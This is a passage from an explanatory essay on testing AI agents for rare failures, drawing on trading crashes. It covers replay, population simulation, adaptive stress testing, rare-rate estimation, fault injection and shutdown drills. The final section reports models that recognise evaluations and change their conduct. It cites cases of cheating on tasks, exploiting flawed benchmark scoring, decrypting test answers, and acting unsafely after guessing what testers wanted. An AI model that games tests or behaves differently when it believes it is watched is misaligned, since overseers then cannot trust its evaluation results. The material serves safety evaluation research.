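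The rule also holds only if the agent meets the same mix of conditions in use as in the test. Suppose an agent fails half the time when prices have just dropped sharply and never fails otherwise. If one in 10,000 of the test cases involves such a drop, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. On a day when a crash affects 20,000 of its 100,000 decisions, the agent will then fail about 10,000 times, even though the limit of 300 a day was correct for an average day.

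Running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Developers learn little more about how an agent would behave in a crash from a million decisions recorded in one quiet month than from a thousand. They need ways to put the agent into conditions it would seldom meet by chance.

### Replaying the past

In historical replay, also called backtesting, a developer feeds an agent old prices and news in order and records the trades it would have made. A replay of a panicky day with heavy trading would have shown the 2010 sell program selling much faster than its owner wanted, but not how those sales would affect the market, because recorded prices do not respond to the agent's trades.

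Developers can add a formula for price impact, but they usually have to fit it to ordinary trading. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, fitted to orders in individual shares, predicted only about an eighth of the E-mini's fall. Many researchers leave out simpler corrections too. Of the 80 trading-agent systems that Xia and colleagues examined in detail, only 47 explicitly counted trading costs and 50 were developed on earlier prices and tested on later ones.

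Testing language models on past events raises a problem that older programs did not have, because the models' training data may include accounts of those events. Wang and Saxena tested this with a hoax from April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House that had injured Barack Obama. With the original wording, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold its shares in 28% of decisions. In most of the other decisions, it named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When Wang and Saxena changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions.

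A developer who had used only the original tweet would have concluded that Gemini was fairly good at spotting false news, when it had only recognised a famous example, which would not help it with a new hoax. Every replay with a language model should include a version with the names, dates and places changed. This is easy to do, though a model might still recognise a well-known event from the pattern of prices.

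Testing an agent on a single hoax can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the 2013 tweet and a later false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually citing a lack of confirmation. But it sold every time it was shown a fake press release from 2000 that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. A business news wire had distributed the press release, which may have made it look more trustworthy.

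OpenAI has adapted replay to general-purpose models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model had used. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

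The method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. This comparison includes only categories where both methods gave a forecast. Forecasting no change from the previous model did about as well overall for GPT-5.4, because many of its rates hardly changed.

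The replay's largest error was an underestimate by a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the replay system and the real one. They also replayed only one reply at a time, so the method would miss a conversation in which the new model's own earlier answers gradually led it astray. Testing a trading agent on recorded prices has the same weakness, because those prices do not react to the agent's trades.

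Replay is also likely to miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Testing a population of agents

A population test puts many agents in one simulated market, where each agent's orders move the price the others see. The tester applies a shock, repeats the run with different random events, and then changes the number and mix of agents. Such a test could have exposed dangers that no test of a single firm's program could, such as similar funds deepening one another's losses by selling, as happened in August 2007, or market makers all pausing at the same price.

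The results of a population test depend heavily on how the tester expects the other traders to behave. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, simulated a Bitcoin futures market with 100 traders. Some followed the trend, some bought after large falls, some traded at random, and the market makers stopped quoting when volatility passed a threshold. When a language model suggested values for traits such as how aggressively each type traded, based on data from 66 real episodes, 17.6% of the 500 runs crashed, compared with 0.8% when the values were drawn at random from broad ranges.

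The market's basic design was the same both times, so the 22-fold difference in the crash rate came from assumptions about behaviour. Neither rate measures how often real Bitcoin futures crash. Simulations like this are more useful for comparing safeguards, but a tester should still check that the safeguard that did best still does when the assumptions change.

Testing the agents' decisions more often would remove one source of doubt. Wang and Saxena's simulation used nine answers from a model for each market condition. If none of the nine is a sale, the true chance of selling could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. To see how much this mattered, they drew new sets of nine from those answers. With 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs in which a sell program caused a crash ranged from none to all, depending on the draw. The crashes after the fake headline were much more certain, because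 Gemini and DeepSeek had sold every time.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulation wastes most of its time on days when nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing uses a second program, the solver, to search for failures. At each step, the solver chooses an event in the agent's environment, such as a cancelled bid or a rise in margin. The simulator then runs the agent's response and sends the solver the event's probability and whether a failure has occurred. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how the solver learns from these signals by reinforcement learning, repeating the kinds of choices that earned a high score.

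*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the objective as

maximise P(s(0), a(0), …, s(t), a(t))

subject to s(t) ∈ E.

Here, s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is the event the solver chooses, and E is the set of states that count as failures. The solver searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in E. If it ignored probability, it might report a failure too unlikely to be useful, such as one caused by every other trader leaving the market at once.

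The method treats the agent as a black box, so it works on both language models and programs with human-readable rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used it to find the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close despite a prototype collision-avoidance system. A variant looks for situations in which one version of a system fails and another does not. Citigroup could have used this variant to look for orders that its old router blocked and its new one let through, which could have revealed that engineers had switched off checks by mistake in January 2021.

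The basis trade of March 2020 illustrates the ordinary version. The hypothetical hedge fund in the earlier example could survive a loss of 30 cents per $100 or a rise in margin from 1% to 1.5%, but not both. Suppose that in the simulator the loss has a one in 200 chance and the margin rise has a one in 100 chance. If the two are simulated as independent events, the chance of both is one in 20,000. But clearing houses raise margin when prices are volatile, which is also when such losses happen. If margin rises in one of every four cases where the fund has the loss, the chance of both is one in 800.

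A solver using the first simulator might rank this failure below many others and never report it. The search results are only as accurate as the simulator's probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for rare regimes.

Even when a search correctly identifies the likeliest path to failure, that path may account for only a small part of the total risk. If the likeliest path has a chance of one in 20,000 but a thousand others each have a chance of one in a million, the others together are 20 times as likely. The search may also find nothing. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a solver rewarded for choosing probable events may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. They avoided this problem in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian by using Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems where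 rewards give little guidance. A search that finds no failure is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester has first shown that the solver can find a deliberately planted fault.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

A language model's answers to the same request vary, so one harmless answer shows little about how it will behave, even in the situation tested. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked each one 10,000 times.

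Asking everything 10,000 times is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost by importance sampling, in which they altered the model to fail more often and then corrected for the change. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, q(x) the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

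Suppose the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give each harmful answer. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need many thousands of answers to measure a rate that low. In experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model makes only some failures more common. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original agent also has a one-in-10,000 chance of misreading an options order, and the alteration leaves that chance unchanged. In about 95% of tests with 500 answers, no such error would appear, and the estimate would be half the true failure rate. In most of the others, a single error with a weight of 1 would raise the estimate to about ten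 times the true rate.

Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst situations in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each question's probability p of producing a bad answer and turned it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

They found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. If Q(n) is the score that one question in n exceeds, then

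log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b,

where a and b come from the ten highest scores in the test. An invented example shows what the line implies. The first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts.

| Number of questions | Chance that the worst one produces a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

None of the 1,000 tested questions would look alarming, but a million questions would probably include one that produces a bad answer about 5% of the time.

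Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of questions. They used 900 questions about making dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points in the harder cases, where no job description in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not.

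These are good results for such small tests, though the models are old and multiple-choice answers may not match what an agent does. The main limitation is that the larger sets contained the same kinds of questions as the small ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that forecasts tend to be too low when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. The market-neutral funds of 2007 had this problem, since their earlier returns included no forced sale by a large rival.

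The method suits failures that also occur in milder forms. Before the $444 billion basket, the same Citigroup desk had made smaller mistakes, and their sizes might have shown that a limit on total value was worth having. Knight's dormant code, by contrast, had produced no near misses to extrapolate from.

### Unused functions, broken inputs and drills

Testers can find a fault like Knight's by running every part of a program at least once. They list each setting and message the program accepts, send an order that uses each one, and check that the output matches the order they sent. Coverage tools record which lines of code have run, so testers can see which ones the tests missed.

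Developers also need to check that safeguards are switched on. In two trading agents that Wang and Saxena examined, the released code included features that should have reduced risk, but they were switched off. These were FinMem's cautious mode and ContestTrade's contest between strategies. A developer who read the papers, or even searched the code for the features, would have thought they were in use.

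This kind of test becomes difficult when a fault appears only under a combination of settings. A program with 20 yes-or-no settings has more than a million combinations. A language model is even harder to test because it has no list of functions to go through. Testers can run all of the ordinary code around the model, but they can only sample the model's behavior.

Fault injection means breaking an agent's inputs on purpose. A tester might freeze the price feed, drop the message confirming a trade, or send the same order twice. At Citigroup, cutting off the index price in a rehearsal would have revealed the misleading total that later reassured the trader. Fault injection is especially useful for AI agents because unexpected failures of a model's tools often induce misaligned behaviour, as Williams and colleagues note. But testers inject only the faults they think of. A firm that had tested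 its market-making program with bad data in 2010 would have seen it pause as intended, without learning that its competitors' programs would pause too.

In a staged release, a firm gives a new agent a little real work, checks the results and gradually adds more. The firm should judge each stage by which situations the agent has handled as well as how long it has run, since none of Knight's stages included the kind of order that triggered the old code. Small stages also can't reveal failures that occur only with many agents, like the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

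Failures found at each stage should be turned into new tests. OpenAI did this after several incidents led it to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks. It found that a model that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use. Incidents show what the designers overlooked, which makes them a good source of tests, but a firm that adds a test only for the last accident repeats Knight's mistake of 2011.

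A shutdown drill tests whether staff can stop an agent without first finding the fault. They stop it on a busy day, time the shutdown, and check that its outstanding orders are gone and that somebody can manage what it leaves behind. At the average rate of Knight's losses, a team that disconnected the router within five minutes would have limited the damage to about $50 million, even without knowing the cause. Many firms may be unable to hold such a drill. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

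### A test plan for a hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose 300 hospitals use copies of an AI agent to order medicines from one wholesaler. Each copy reads stock levels, patient numbers and suppliers' notices, and places 200 orders a day without a pharmacist's approval. Together they place 60,000 orders a day, so even 3,000 tests without a failure would not rule out 60 bad orders a day.

Before testing, the developer writes down what counts as a failure, such as a hospital running out of an essential medicine or an order ten times the usual size.

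| Test | What the testers do | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Use records from a past shortage, once unchanged and once with new drug names, suppliers and dates | The agent copes only with the original version |
| Population test | Send a false report of a shortage to 300 copies that share a simulated wholesaler | The copies empty the warehouse |
| Search | Let a solver vary deliveries, demand and notices | A fairly likely series of events leaves a hospital without an essential medicine |
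| Rate estimate | Put 1,000 situations to the agent hundreds of times each and extrapolate from the ten worst | The forecast for a year's orders is above a limit set in advance |
| Unused functions | Send an order through every mode, including product recalls | Any mode orders more than the hospital requested |
| Fault injection | Report stock as −1, or lose the confirmation of an order | The agent orders again what is already on its way |
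| Staged release | Start with 3 hospitals, then 30, then 300, and wait for real supply problems at each stage | Failures are more common than the forecast |
| Shutdown drill | Switch the agent off on a busy day | Staff cannot take over the ordering within an hour |

A developer would be most tempted to skip the population test, because each hospital's agent seems to do a separate job. Suppose the wholesaler holds enough stock to supply all 300 hospitals for ten days, and the agents read a false report that a drug may run short. To each agent, ordering 30 days' supply looks prudent. If all 300 do so, the wholesaler can fill the orders of 100 hospitals and has nothing left for the other 200, so the false report causes a real shortage.

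A limit outside the model would prevent this. If no hospital can have more than seven days' supply on order, the 300 agents together can claim only seven of the ten days in stock. The limit must include orders that have not yet arrived, or the agents could order again the next day. Hospitals already use similar automatic limits to block prescriptions with doses outside the normal range.

In a real emergency, a hospital may need more than seven days' supply, so a pharmacist should be able to lift the limit. That brings back some of the risk, because 300 pharmacists will be reading the same report. The testers could include the pharmacists' likely decisions in the simulation, but they would have to guess them, as in the Bitcoin market.

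### Where the market analogy weakens

A trading agent has a narrow job, and its owner can measure the damage in dollars as it happens, so a simple program can enforce a loss limit. Many general-purpose agents do work whose harm can't be measured so quickly. If an agent sends a patient's records to the wrong person or cites an invented precedent in a court filing, no account balance changes. Somebody has to notice the error, and the graders used in tests, often language models themselves, may miss it too.

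In other respects trading is the harder case. Wang and Saxena rated seven fields on six features that make a faulty agent more harmful, including how fast the harm arrives, whether people can undo it, and how strongly one agent's actions affect others. Trading was the only field they rated high on all six. In medicine and law, a pharmacist or lawyer usually has a chance to stop an agent's mistake before it does harm, although that helps only while they check its work. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, but they suggest that the lessons about limits and interaction should apply well to agents that write software or move cryptocurrency, which share many of trading's features.

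The 2010 sell program would have done the same thing in a simulator as in the market if it had received the same data, whereas a language model may recognise that it is in a simulator and behave differently.

### Agents that notice the test

Recent models are very good at telling tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the standard tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Tests were often recognizable by their format, such as a question that looked like one from an exam. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in this ability within a few months. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which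 the model went further, working out which test it was taking and decrypting the answers.

A model's ability to notice a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the clearest sign of a change, from a task that gave models a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these findings tentative, and they come from a few days' work on a single task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with a flaw in its scoring, so its good record on tasks designed as traps probably made it look more honest than it was.

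*SayDo* (2026), a study of robots, found a difference in the same direction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. However, the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case the model suspected a test, considered refusing, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

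That example fits the most informative recent result. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas most people worry that models will do better in tests than in real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for greatly improved its results if the description was right and made them much worse if it was wrong.

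A model's behavior may depend more on what it infers the test measures than on whether it suspects a test. A trading agent that treats a simulation as a test of profit might take risks it would avoid with a customer's money, while one that treats it as a test of caution might sell at the first bad headline. Wang and Saxena's market snapshots were plainly artificial, so the selling rates they measured could be higher or lower than those in real accounts. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes more generally that a model may behave well because someone is watching or badly because it infers that nothing is at stake.

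The size of the effect varied in other experiments. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes hardly affected open models' answers. The experiments used different models and tasks, so both results may be right.

Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts such remarks in its own safety tests but warns that a model may notice a test without saying so. Examining the model's internal activity can help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals in all six models it studied that partly separated test prompts from real ones. Anthropic used internal signals in its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure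 the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's report gives little idea of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, which users need to know.

More realistic tests are a partial solution. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents that use tools, because the simulated tools must give believable replies. The researchers had another model imitate the tools and asked a judge to pick the real record from a pair. At first the judge chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the imitator received the original record, a copy of the code, past tool replies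 and read-only access to other services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

A trading agent may also be able to detect that it is being tested. A tester can connect it to live prices and intercept its orders. This would look real at first, but an agent that sells a large position and sees no effect on the price has a clue that its order never reached the market. Small live trades would remove the clue, but they cannot show what the agent would do with a large position in a crash.

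Limits outside the model avoid much of this problem, since a cap on orders works the same way whether or not the agent treats its situation as a test. For behaviour that no cap can catch, Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish a forecast of each failure rate before release and measure the rate afterwards. A large gap would show that the tests had been misleading, but only after the agent had begun to act on real accounts.
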